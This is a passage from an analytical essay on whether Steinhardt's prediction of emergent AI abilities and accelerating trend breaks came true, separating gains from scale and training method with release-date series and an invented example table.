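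A threshold in usefulness could explain why the change felt bigger than the scores suggest. If an agent saves time only when it gets at least 60 percent of tasks right, because below that checking and correcting its work takes longer than doing the work yourself, then an agent that improves from 55 to 65 percent becomes worth using every day. Willison's description fits this explanation. He had avoided coding agents when he had to correct them too often, and he describes Opus 4.5 as the first whose default result was generally right. In 3D modelling, he describes improvement over several models, beginning with Fable 5.

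His dates also get closer together, as Steinhardt's did. If the first point marks the start of a 12-month period, the other two come after about 7 and 10 months. If those two dates were random within the period, their average would be at least this late 17 percent of the time. Adding Fable 5.2, the one case he couldn't decide about, lowers this to 4 percent, so whether the list seems to show an acceleration depends on that case.

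### Time is not scale

All of these series use release dates, while Steinhardt's claim was about what happens when the scale of a system increases. Companies change the training method, the data and the amount of computation between releases, so a rise over time may have little to do with scale. In the invented example below, a better method adds 30 points at every size:

| Score in percent | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
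|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| New method | 50 | 55 | 60 |

If a company releases a small and a medium model using an old method, then a medium and a large model using a new one, and they score 20, 25, 55 and 60 percent in that order, a plot of scores over time will show a 30-point jump in the middle. The models on either side of that jump are the same size, so the gain comes from the new method. Within each method, the larger model scores only 5 points higher.

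Changes in method, rather than scale, may have repeatedly advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, many with far less, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Some of these models advanced the frontier. To separate the effects of scale and method, outsiders would need several models of different sizes trained in the same way. OpenAI published such a series for GPT-3, but companies rarely do so for frontier models.

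The jump of 2024 is a borderline case. Companies introduced a new method, but they also did much more reinforcement learning and let models write far longer answers. If scale includes these two increases, reasoning models may be a good example of a quantitative change that produced a qualitative one. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to tell which mattered most.

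### Whether Steinhardt's prediction came true

Steinhardt's prediction has clearly come true if a transition means a new kind of ability. AI systems can now resolve famous open problems in mathematics and carry out programming projects on their own, and none could do either in January 2022. His broad definition of emergence allows gradual change, so these abilities count as emergent as long as increases in scale contributed to them.

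Steinhardt's prediction that more jumps would come has probably come true as well. The best example is the rise in the index when reasoning models appeared, because it is large compared with the earlier trend, occurs at two companies and can't easily be an effect of one metric. But one further jump in almost five years was likely, and this one came mainly from changes after pretraining, where his examples of few-shot learning and grokking would not have suggested looking.

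The frontier record gives less support to the idea that trends break more and more often. The breaks in 2024, late 2025 and February 2026 occurred in three different series: OpenAI's capability, Anthropic's capability and OpenAI's pretraining loss. Researchers have identified only one major break in each series so far, so the shrinking gaps between the dates do not show that any one trend is breaking more often. If Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed version of OpenAI's, the first two breaks have the same cause.

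None of these series can show whether most abilities arrive in jumps, because an index combines many abilities into one number. Epoch AI's data could help answer this if researchers tracked every benchmark separately, including those with slow progress, and corrected each one for the S-shaped curve. They would still have to group the results by company and training method to find out how many jumps came from scale.
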